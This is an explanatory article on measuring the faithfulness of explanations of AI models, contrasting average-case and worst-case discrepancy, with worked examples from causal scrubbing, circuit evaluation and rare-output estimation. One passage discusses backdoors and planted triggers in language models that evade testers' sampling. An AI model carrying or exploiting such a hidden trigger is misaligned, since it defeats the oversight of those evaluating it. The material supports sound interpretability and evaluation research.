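# Average-case and worst-case faithfulness of explanations of AI models

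## Faithfulness as agreement over a set of inputs

An explanation of an AI model is an account, in terms a person can follow, of what the model does or how it computes its outputs. People need explanations because nobody writes down the rule a neural network learns. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. A lender who turns down an applicant, or an engineer deciding whether a model is safe to release, may still want to know the rule. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining models, but the explanations can be wrong.

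Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is right about the model. Researchers usually measure it by comparing what the explanation implies with what the model does on a collection of typical inputs, then reporting the average agreement. An explanation can have high average-case faithfulness and still be completely wrong on a few inputs, and those inputs may matter more than the rest (a rare sort of patient, say, or a phrase that an attacker has chosen). Worst-case faithfulness is stricter because it requires the explanation to be right, or nearly right, on every input in a stated set. Several standards lie between these two, and all of them start by comparing the explanation with the model on a single input.

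### What an explanation predicts

Let f denote the model and f(x) its output on an input x. To test an explanation, an analyst has to derive a prediction about f from it and check that prediction. Four kinds of explanation recur in the literature, and they yield predictions about different things.

A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that an analyst fits to imitate f and then reads in its place. Because a surrogate predicts f(x), its accuracy is its agreement with f, regardless of the labels in the original data. A toy example in *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) measures this agreement on a grid of points that spans the range of the data. A local surrogate imitates f only near one input, so a crude model has less of f's behavior to match. The popular method LIME builds local surrogates.

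A feature attribution gives each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a score for its contribution to the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats these scores as claims that can be tested by experiment. Erasing the high-scoring words should change the decision, and erasing the low-scoring ones should leave it the same. Some methods also make a numerical claim. In integrated gradients, for example, as described in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), the scores must add up to the difference between the output on the actual input and the output at a chosen baseline, typically all zeros.

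A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a given task. If they are right, the network's output should stay the same when the components outside the circuit stop contributing normally. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests this by replacing the contributions from outside the circuit with those from a different input, then comparing the output with that of the intact network. This kind of replacement is a form of ablation.

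A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in French. On its own, it predicts only that property, not f(x). *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions for a pattern of activity to represent a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and an experimenter must be able to make the model treat one case as the other by patching in activity from another input. A successful probe establishes only the first condition. The other two concern the model's behaviour, and testing them requires intervening on the network.

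Prose explanations fit the scheme less neatly, but they can also yield predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe forward simulation, a test by Doshi-Velez and Kim in which people see the input and the explanation and guess the model's output.

### The discrepancy on one input

The explanation's prediction is g(x), and the discrepancy d(x) measures how far g(x) is from f(x), with zero meaning perfect agreement. If f outputs a label, d(x) can be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. If f outputs a quantity, d(x) can be the absolute difference. Language models output a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. To compare these probability distributions, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the circuit gives less probability to a word that has high probability under the full model.

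The choice of measure affects how large an error can appear. A mismatch between labels counts for at most 1, while the KL divergence has no upper limit. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) measures how far a model strays from a trusted reference model. It uses the score behind a classifier's label because scores show how much two models disagree, not just whether they do.

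The value of d(x) depends only on the model's output and the explanation's prediction, so an explanation can be faithful even if people find it unconvincing or the model often gets the task wrong.

Convincingness is usually called plausibility, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines without regard to whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but misdescribes the model. This combination may be the worst, since the judge has no way to notice the error. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions,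 because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would have no connection to how the model decides.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) takes up Camburu's warning against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer, since a model may reach the right answer another way. Jacovi and Goldberg keep human-supplied labels out of tests of faithfulness because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. An explanation can be faithful even if the model it describes is terrible, such as one that rejects anyone whose surname is longer than eight letters.

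A harder distinction within faithfulness is between getting the outputs right and getting the computation right. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an open language model can stand in for a closed one whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. The researchers gave eleven models the same yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far each deletion moved each model's leaning towards yes or no. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.718 for the original leanings and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. Models that agree on the answer therefore often disagree on which sentences drive it. Part of the gap arises because two models that both answer correctly will lean the same way. The gap narrows once the researchers account for the true answer, and reverses on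 questions that both models answer correctly.

Testing a claim about computation requires comparing more than outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* compares the intermediate steps that an explanation gives with the network's activity at each layer. Geiger and colleagues compare how the explanation and the network respond to the same interventions. Here x is an intervention, and setting the model's input is one such intervention. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A low d(x) is evidence about the aspect that was measured.

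### Summing up over many inputs

A single d(x) settles little. To say something about an explanation in general, researchers collapse many discrepancies into one number, and they have several ways of doing it:

- The mean is the average of d(x) when x comes from a stated probability distribution P.
- A percentile marks a point in the ranking. The 99th percentile is the smallest number that d(x) does not exceed on at least 99% of inputs from P.
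- The mean of the worst share is the average of d(x) over, say, the 1% of inputs from P where d(x) is largest. That 1% is the tail, and unlike the percentile this measure takes account of how bad things get inside it.
- The largest value is the maximum of d(x) over a stated set C. Probabilities play no part in it.
- The mean within a group is the average over those inputs from P that belong to the group, for example patients over eighty.

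Each of these needs a P or a C. Roughgarden's *Distributional Analysis* (2020) points out that, throughout computer science, average-case performance always means performance with respect to a specific distribution, and that an algorithm can be overfitted to its designer's assumption about the inputs. Geiger and colleagues' definition of graded faithfulness likewise requires choosing a probability distribution, along with a measure of distance and a statistic such as the mean. They note that Beckers and colleagues take the maximum distance instead, and so don't need the distribution. The choices vary a good deal in practice. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists 34 works that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original model's. Some of the variants it describes compute agreement class by class, and others within a neighbourhood of one input.

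The worst case also depends on a choice, because someone has to choose C. Wei and colleagues call C the certification set and want it to contain every input the model might conceivably receive, however improbable. Their example is a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, which is very rare but physically possible. C may also extend beyond the training data, as when developers trained a model on men and want to know how badly it could do on women. It can also be narrower, such as a single age group, when the maximum within that group is of interest.

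Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that the mean discrepancy never exceeds the largest one, whatever the distribution. A guarantee about the largest discrepancy over C therefore covers the mean under every distribution on C, including those nobody anticipated. A guarantee about the mean does not cover the largest discrepancy, which can be much larger, as a small example shows.

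### A model with one exception

Suppose each input is a string of 21 bits, and all 2,097,152 possible inputs are equally likely. The model returns the first bit unless the other 20 bits match a certain fixed pattern, in which case it returns the opposite. The explanation of the model is "it returns the first bit".

Random bits match the pattern once in 2^20 (1,048,576) draws on average. The explanation is wrong exactly when they match, so its mean error is about one in a million and its 99.99th percentile error is zero. Testing it on a thousand random inputs would almost certainly reveal no errors. But the explanation is as wrong as it can be on two of the possible inputs, one for each value of the first bit.

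If someone who knows the pattern supplies the inputs and includes it in every one, the mean error rises from one in a million to 100%. The model, the explanation and the discrepancy on each input are the same as before; only the frequencies of the inputs have changed. The table also includes a milder case, in which one input in a thousand carries the pattern.

| Summary of the error (0 = none, 1 = total) | Random bits | Pattern in 1 input in 1,000 | Pattern every time |
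|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.00000095 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the worst 0.01% | 0.0095 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean within the group that carries the pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest value over all 21-bit inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest value over inputs without the pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows both show worst cases, but their values are at opposite ends of the scale, so the claim that the explanation holds "in the worst case" is true for one set of inputs and false for the other.

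Feature attribution would not have helped an analyst who looked at typical inputs. If she flipped one bit at a time and watched the output, she would find that only the first bit affects it on all but 42 of the 2,097,152 inputs. On an input that contains the pattern, all 21 bits affect the output, because flipping any bit after the first breaks the match.

The example also shows that an explanation's faithfulness doesn't depend on how well the model performs. The explanation is wrong on the same two inputs whatever the developers wanted the model to do. The model is nearly perfect if they wanted it to return the first bit, which is the behavior the explanation describes, and flawless if they wanted the exception.

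The model in this example is contrived, but Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model it explains must differ from it on some inputs. Here, the explanation is simpler because it leaves out the 20-bit pattern. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar argument informally. They call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, including degrees for particular regions of the input space. Neither argument shows where the errors occur or that they must be large in every case, since their size depends on the model.

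### How untypical inputs arise

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs on which people use an explanation differ from those on which someone made or tested it. This can happen without anyone intending it, as when a hospital buys a model that its makers tested in another city, or a spam filter has to classify next year's spam. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, make a corresponding distinction between an explanation's accuracy, which is its fit to the data available when someone devised it, and its fruitfulness, which is its fit to data that come later. The later data may resemble the earlier data or differ from them. Researchers may also look for cases that would refute the explanation, which is a much harder test than taking another sample from the old source.

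Other inputs are atypical because no real process would produce them. An image with every pixel set at random looks like television static and practically never like a face. Real photographs take up a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and researchers call that part the data manifold. Off-manifold inputs lie outside it, such as the static or, in tabular data, a row describing a four-year-old with a mortgage. Training does little or nothing to constrain a model's outputs on such inputs, so the outputs can be arbitrary. Some explanation methods still query the model on these inputs.

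The set of inputs, C, is also hard to choose. Wei and colleagues think the whole input space may be too unrepresentative for high-dimensional data. They suggest including everything within a certain distance of some observed example, where the distance need not be small. A small distance excludes inputs that an attacker could send, while a large one can include inputs with large discrepancies that may never matter to anyone.

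A trigger is a rare input pattern that switches on behaviour the model does not otherwise show, like the 20 bits in the example. A model with a planted trigger has a backdoor, and researchers have built language models with backdoors to study them. Triggers can also arise by accident. For example, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some components outside the circuits they tested are dormant in normal contexts and become active only on certain inputs, which would be a milder form of trigger. A planted trigger is worse because the person who knows it can decide how often it appears, which makes even a tester's careful estimate of its frequency useless.

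The 21-bit model agrees with its explanation on every input that a tester is likely to see. A model with no exception would too, so a tester cannot tell the two apart from their behaviour on typical inputs. When does agreement on typical inputs justify trusting the explanation on other inputs?

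## How an average score hides errors

A good average score doesn't guarantee that an explanation agrees with the model even on typical inputs, which a tester needs to know before asking whether the agreement carries over to other inputs. An average can hide errors in two ways. In dilution, a few large errors barely change the average because they are mixed with many small ones, as happens with the exception in the 21-bit model. In cancellation, errors of opposite sign offset each other. If an explanation's predictions are 5 too high on half the inputs and 5 too low on the other half, its mean signed error is 0, the same as a perfect explanation's, although every prediction is wrong.

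Diluted errors still raise the mean error, so a tester can detect them with enough inputs, but errors that cancel out don't affect the average, however many inputs the tester adds. Errors can cancel when a tester averages a score for the original model, averages the same score for an altered version that stands for the explanation, and then compares the two averages, as in causal scrubbing, a test of claims about a network's internal workings. They cannot cancel when the tester averages the discrepancy on each input, because a discrepancy is never negative and the mean is zero only if every discrepancy is zero.

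### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a method in which the claim being tested determines which ablations to perform. Redwood's researchers were dissatisfied with how their field checked its explanations, which typically involved devising a new ablation for each claim.

A hypothesis has three parts: a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram that a person can read, and a list matching the network's components to steps of the simpler diagram. Each component passes a value, called its activation, to later components. Redwood Research's example is a network that receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component B checks whether the second does, and component D is true if either check succeeds. The third number and component C are irrelevant.

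If the hypothesis is right, some activations should be interchangeable between inputs. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so a tester who runs the network on the first list can use A's activation from the second without changing the output. She can take C's activation from any input. She can't swap in B's activation from the second list, because the second number exceeds 3 only in the first list.

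Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits, all in the same run:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each component that has a counterpart in the simpler diagram, draw a new input at random from those that give the counterpart the same value as the reference does, and use the new input to produce the component's activation.
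3. That activation depends on earlier components, so repeat step 2 for them, with the new input as their reference.
4. For components without a counterpart, use the activation from an input drawn with no restriction.
5. Compute the output and record its loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer for the original reference input.
6. Repeat many times and take the average.

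The average loss should hardly change if the hypothesis is accurate. Redwood Research treats the size of this change as a reasonable proxy for faithfulness, but acknowledges that the test is too weak to rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier account of the same method, express the result as a percentage:

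loss recovered = (L_swapped − L_random) / (L_model − L_random) × 100%

L_model is the network's ordinary average loss, and L_swapped is the average loss after the swaps. L_random is the average loss after shuffling the correct answers so that they no longer correspond to the outputs. A hypothesis scores 100% if the swaps leave the average loss unchanged, and 0% if they raise it as much as shuffling does. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't the share of the network's behaviour that the hypothesis explains. A score above zero is also easy to get, because predicting sensible probabilities without using the input would give a lower loss than shuffling the answers.

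Chan and colleagues give two reasons for comparing averages rather than the outputs themselves. First, some of what a network does is noise, and a test that compared all the outputs would require a hypothesis to account for the noise as well. Even an untrained network with random weights would need a full explanation, although it does nothing interesting. Second, matching every output would still not prove a claim about the internals.

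Average scores do catch many mistakes. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a post that tries the method on small artificial computations whose workings are known, first tests 24 hypotheses about the fixed order in which a computation adds four digits. The hypotheses equivalent to the truth had a loss of about zero, and the loss rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong. On a small network that checks whether brackets balance, Chan and colleagues found that their broad account held up but some of their more detailed claims did not.

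### Two wrong hypotheses that pass

The adding computation made no errors of its own, so swaps could only make it worse, but swaps can accidentally improve a model that is often wrong. The XOR example in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* uses the four two-bit inputs equally often, and the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The model returns the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second.

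Under this hypothesis, a tester may replace any input with another that has the same second bit. This randomizes the first bit, which is the only one the model uses.

| Input | Correct answer | Model's output | Error before swaps | Average error after swaps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
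| Mean | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The swaps change the expected error on every input, but the changes sum to zero. In a simulation with 10,000 draws, the loss after the swaps was 0.51, and the authors attribute the extra 0.01 to sampling noise. A direct comparison would have immediately shown that the hypothesis was wrong, because the first and second bits differ on half the inputs.

The example is a little unfair as evidence against causal scrubbing. The model does no better than shuffled answers, which also have a loss of 0.50, so there is no performance for the swaps to remove. The post gives the loss recovered as 100%, but the formula divides zero by zero here.

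The other example concerns a model that does much better than chance. Each input is a list of digits from 0 to 9 followed by either −1 or +1. The correct answer is the sum of the whole list. The model computes this sum and adds 2, so its error is always 2. According to the hypothesis, the last number plays no part, so a tester can replace it with the last number from any other list. Here are the four equally likely cases for a list whose other numbers add up to 12.

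| Last number | Replacement | Correct sum | Output after swap | Error after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 11 | 13 | 2 |

The mean error is still 2.0, compared with 6.0 for shuffled answers, so the loss recovered is 100%. But a quarter of the runs now have no error, because the swap happens to undo the model's mistake, and another quarter have twice as much as before.

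The model's mistake makes this possible. Without the offset, the same swaps would raise the mean error from 0 to 1.0, and with an offset of 1 they would raise it from 1.0 to 1.5. With an offset of 2 or more, their effects on the mean cancel completely. The authors therefore advise caution with models that perform poorly on the task. Both of their examples are artificial, and they make no claim about how often such cases occur in trained networks.

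### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to look at the loss on each input before averaging. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends this and reports that researchers at Redwood had already begun to do it. This check reveals the errors in both hypotheses. In the XOR case, the expected error on every input changes by 0.5. In the offset case, the expected error falls from 2 to 1 on lists that end in +1 and rises from 2 to 3 on lists that end in −1.

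Even on a single input, the model's output can change while the loss stays the same. If the correct answer is 10, outputs of 8 and 12 are equally wrong. A critic in the discussion below the post therefore wanted to compare the model's outputs before and after the swaps and average the differences, which is the same as the mean discrepancy. A defender of the method objected that this would penalize a hypothesis for failing to reproduce random interference inside the network. The defender also said that researchers often want to explain an average, for instance why a model does well on a validation set, in the hope of predicting how it will do on other data.

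A component of a model may have no net effect on the loss over one dataset and a large effect over another. For example, a leftover piece of memorised computation could look like harmless noise on the test data but ruin the model's performance on other data. If the purpose of an explanation is to predict behaviour on new data, it needs to cover such components.

In the same discussion, one of causal scrubbing's developers suggested a more drastic change. A tester could look for the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst, instead of choosing among them at random. In the XOR case, the tester would exchange 00 and 10 with each other and leave alone 01 and 11, where the model is already wrong. This would raise the mean error from 0.5 to 1.0. In the offset case, the tester would always put in +1, which would raise the mean error from 2.0 to 3.0.

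She has to pick the replacements herself. The developer thought the search amounted to letting an adversary add further restrictions to the hypothesis, then randomly swapping the inputs that remain interchangeable. That is not enough in the offset case, because within any group of interchangeable lists, a random draw replaces +1 with −1 as often as the reverse, and the errors cancel again. Another participant pointed out that, in general, a single, deliberately chosen replacement can be a harsher test than any such grouping.

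A maximum also discards information. One of the post's authors expected it to be less smooth than an average and to reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is. In the 21-bit model, "it returns the first bit" is wrong on only two inputs and "it returns the opposite of the first bit" is wrong on all but two, yet both have a largest error of 1. A researcher who improves a hypothesis step by step needs to see whether each step helped, but the maximum may not change until the last step.

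Neither repair reduces dilution much unless the tester can find the inputs that matter, and a random sample of ordinary size will probably miss the pattern in the 21-bit model.

### Different mechanisms with the same results

Even a hypothesis that passes when each input is checked individually can still describe the wrong mechanism. Two sorting programs can use different procedures and return the same sorted list every time. If a hypothesis treats a group of components as one step called "sort", causal scrubbing checks only that the group sorts, not how it does so. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates this with a computation that compares two numbers from 1 to 9. A simpler but wrong hypothesis about how the computation works has a loss of 0, the same as the correct hypothesis. Shuffling the answers gives a loss of 0.49.

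The equivalence holds only on the test set. For example, a model that checks whether a² is greater than b² gives the same answers as one that checks whether a is greater than b if every test input is positive, but the two disagree when a is −5 and b is 2. A hypothesis therefore fits every implementation that behaves the same way on the test set, including any that behave differently on other inputs. The authors conclude that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

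A more detailed hypothesis rules out more possibilities. If it divides the sorting into several steps, each matched to its own components, it would fail if the network sorted in a different way. But Chan and colleagues also let a researcher redraw the network's diagram in any form that gives the same results on the dataset, and they call this one of the method's biggest theoretical problems. From their experience with the bracket checker, they concluded that testing needs something like an adversary who tries to show that a hypothesis is false.

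### Maxima and expectations in causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing has a counterpart in the theory of causal models, where researchers ask how well a simple model of a system approximates a detailed one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) is motivated by modeling in the sciences, and its main example is El Niño, the recurrent warming of the equatorial Pacific. The detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points on a grid. The simplified model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, and a function τ maps states of the detailed model to states of the simplified one.

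Let i be an intervention on the detailed model, such as setting the winds to a certain pattern, and let u be the context, the background conditions that come from outside the model. One can get a prediction in simplified terms either by running the detailed model and translating the outcome with τ, or by translating the intervention and context and then running the simplified model. Let d(u, i) be the distance between the two predictions. If it is zero for every u and i, the abstraction is exact.

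For abstractions that are only approximate, the basic definition takes the worst case over everything:

distance = max over i and u of d(u, i)

When the contexts have probabilities P(u), an expectation replaces one of the two maxima:

distance = max over i of Σ_u P(u) d(u, i)

Both definitions use the translation of the contexts that minimizes the distance. For people who care only about serious errors, Beckers and colleagues also define a version that replaces the expectation with the probability that d(u, i) reaches some threshold.

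Another definition also averages over the detailed interventions that could produce the same simplified one, because the worst of them may be irrelevant. Someone who sets a room to 70°F isn't thinking of the case where one corner is superheated and the rest is frozen, but the room still averages 70°F. If the heater has a fan, that case is very unlikely, so averaging over the interventions gives it little weight. The definition still takes the maximum over the simplified interventions, so the simplified model must do well even at its worst temperature setting.

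None of these definitions permits cancellation, because they all take distances before they average. Causal scrubbing, which Geiger and colleagues later brought into the same theory, instead averages the loss before comparing. Dilution can occur wherever an expectation replaces a maximum, and the result then depends on what counts as context and what counts as intervention. Suppose the detailed model is the 21-bit model and the simplified one returns the first bit. If interventions set only the first bit, and the other 20 are context with every combination equally likely, the distance is about one in a million, but it rises to 1 if interventions can set all 21 bits.

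## Estimating the worst errors by sampling

A tester can compare an explanation with a model on many inputs, then average the discrepancies and look at the largest. With a language model, she can test only a sample of the possible inputs, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^47 inputs of just ten fragments. The sample may miss the inputs on which the explanation does worst if they are rare, so the largest discrepancy she finds may not be the largest that exists.

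### Three circuits and a million pairs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the largest discrepancies of three circuits that other researchers had found in small language models. Earlier tests had mostly reported averages. Each circuit belongs to one narrow task:

- Indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small. The model reads "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" and should continue with "Tiffany".
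- Docstring completion, in a four-layer model. The model reads the first line of a Python function and a description of its parameters that breaks off partway, and should name the next parameter.
- Greater-than, also in GPT-2 small. The model reads "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" and should continue with a number above 94.

Each test needs a clean input and a corrupted input that follows the same template with different details. While the network processes the clean input, every connection outside the circuit carries the value it had on the corrupted input.

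The discrepancy is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. Let M(w) be the probability that the full model gives to w as the next word, and C(w) the probability that the circuit gives it. Then

KL divergence = Σ M(w) ln( M(w) / C(w) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the full model is certain of one word, the sum reduces to −ln C(w) for that word. A divergence of 0.7 then means that the circuit gives the word a probability of about one half, and a divergence of 5 means less than 1 in 100.

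For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs and tested all one million combinations. They also tested a million pairs matched as in the original studies. For example, the two sentences in a matched pair for indirect object identification have the same place and object and differ only in the names.

| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
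| Indirect object identification | Freely mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Freely mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Freely mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

In the worst pair, the clean input is the sentence about Tiffany and Sean, and the corrupted input is about Samuel, Adam and Daniel in a garden. The full model's top answer is "Tiffany", but the circuit's is "them", and "Tiffany" is not among its top three. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the bad cases often involve romantic objects. A kiss or a necklace appears in six of the ten worst clean inputs, and when they sorted all the results by object, the circuit did especially badly on these two. But a basketball appears in the other four, and the dataset contains only eight objects, so "romantic" is a guess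 at what the bad cases have in common.

In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit's top answer is "file" in all seven, although none of the clean inputs contains that word. The researchers could not find a wider pattern that held up statistically.

The greater-than circuit did best. Even in its ten worst mixed pairs, its top answer was the same as the full model's. These pairs combine a high clean number with a low corrupted one, such as 94 with 01, and the researchers think they could have predicted that such pairs would be the worst. Only five numbers can follow 94, while 98 numbers can follow 01. If the full model spread its probability evenly over the five and the circuit did the same over the 98, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0. The actual divergence was 5.31, so this explains which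 pairs are worst but only part of the error.

### How much the result shows

With free mixing, the circuits already do badly on average. A mean of 5.15 equals the divergence when the full model is certain of a word and the circuit gives it a probability of 1 in 170. Nobody who saw that average would have trusted the circuit, so these figures are poor evidence that averages can hide very large errors. The matched pairs are better evidence, because on them the circuit for indirect object identification has a mean of only 0.59 but a largest divergence 15 times that, compared with about 3 times the mean under free mixing.

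Whether free mixing is fair depends on what the circuit is claimed to explain. The published account of indirect object identification concerns only names. Some parts of the network find the names, some detect which name occurs twice, and some suppress that name. The place and the object play no role in it, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that changing them in the corrupted sentence should be harmless, but it isn't.

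However, a corrupted input makes the parts outside the circuit carry information about a different sentence, rather than just silencing them. In the "file" cases, this information dominated the output. This shows that those parts can affect the answer, but not whether they normally help with the task or only interfere when a tester gives them information from another sentence.

Matching removes much of this difficulty, but the circuit for indirect object identification still fails on some ordinary sentences. In all ten matched pairs that the researchers list as the worst, the circuit's top answer is the giver instead of the recipient. For example, it has Jacob giving a necklace to Jacob. The full model gets all ten right.

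The figures in the last column are the largest values in a sample, and a larger sample could only raise them. The million pairs are also less varied than their number suggests. In the mixed test they come from only 1,000 clean inputs, and one unlucky corrupted input can give bad results in many pairs, as the docstring results show. Every sentence also came from a template. The researchers expect worse results on inputs they did not try, and ask what would happen with a sentence in which Mary has secret plans to give an atomic bomb.

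Nobody appears to have published a replication. On which measure to use, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that some researchers prefer the KL divergence because it covers the whole vocabulary, while others prefer task accuracy because most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to the task. The greater-than circuit looks much better when measured by task accuracy.

The KL divergence has no upper limit, which makes it especially awkward for measuring the maximum error. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that in the small model Pythia-160M, rounding turns some tiny probabilities into exact zeros and makes the divergence infinite. A single word that the full model hardly ever uses could then determine the worst case.

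Smaller numerical errors do not matter for divergences between 5 and 15. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) checked how accurately a standard software library computes these divergences on the same three tasks, removing one connection at a time. The errors were in scores below about one millionth.

### What a sample can bound

No sample puts a ceiling on the maximum, since an input too rare to turn up could have any discrepancy at all. Percentiles are easier. Suppose a tester wants a number that is very probably at least as large as the true 99th percentile. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give a recipe, in which p is the percentile written as a fraction (here 0.99) and ε is a small safety margin:

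1. Draw n inputs independently and compute the discrepancy on each.
2. Sort the discrepancies from smallest to largest.
3. Take the one at position k, where k is (p + ε) × n, rounded up.

This number is too low only if at least k of the n draws fell below the true percentile. Each draw does so with probability p, so the number of such draws follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The bound therefore holds with probability

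Pr( Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1 )

The formula assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution of discrepancies. Two rows from the researchers' table show the sample sizes it requires. The last column follows from step 3.

| Percentile | Confidence | ε | Samples needed | Discrepancy to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 | The largest |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 | The sixth largest |

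A smaller margin ε gives a tighter bound but requires more samples. For the 95th percentile, cutting ε from 0.04 to 0.01 raises the number of samples from 59 to 1,282.

The method requires independent draws, and the million mixed pairs are not independent. The researchers suggest counting them as 1,000 draws, which is too cautious. Even with 1,000 draws, the bound for the 99th percentile holds with a probability of about 93% when ε is 0.005.

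The row with 59 samples follows from a general rule. Suppose an explanation fails, meaning its discrepancy exceeds some threshold, on a share r of inputs. The probability that n independent draws all miss the failures is (1 − r)^n. This drops to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in n draws can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 59 draws this limit is about 5%, so the largest of 59 discrepancies is, with 95% confidence, an upper bound on the 95th percentile.

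The rule requires many samples when failures are rare. The 21-bit model's explanation fails on one in 2^20 random inputs, so a tester needs about 3.1 million draws for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Only 2,097,152 inputs exist, so it would be better to try each of them once. A language model has too many possible inputs for that. If a million draws show no failures, the failure rate could still be three in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a billion daily queries.

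Some researchers try to extrapolate from a sample to queries outside it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each query in an evaluation set. If F(τ) is the share of queries for which this probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. The researchers estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries, and the formula worked well on the other 70%. But the set consisted of 309 queries in 25 paraphrases each, so some of the new queries may have been rewordings of those used to estimate F.

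*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, to predict how risk grows with the number of queries. It does not account for changes in the kind of queries. The alternative is to search for bad inputs directly, but a search can find cases too rare to matter or miss real ones by covering the wrong inputs.

A tester could extrapolate discrepancies in the same way if they grow gradually towards the tail. In the 21-bit model, every discrepancy in the sample is zero until the pattern appears, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

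### Estimating events that the sample misses

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study low-probability estimation, which means estimating how often a precisely defined event occurs from too few runs of the model to expect to see it. The event could be that an explanation's discrepancy exceeds a threshold. Wu and Hilton use a simpler event, in which the model's top prediction for the next token (a word or word fragment) is a particular token that is almost never its top prediction.

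The researchers tested three small language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight distributions of inputs, such as random hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words in random order. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often the model ranked each token first. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, so a plain random sample would nearly always contain no example of the chosen token, and a tester relying on it could do no better than guess the same small probability every time.

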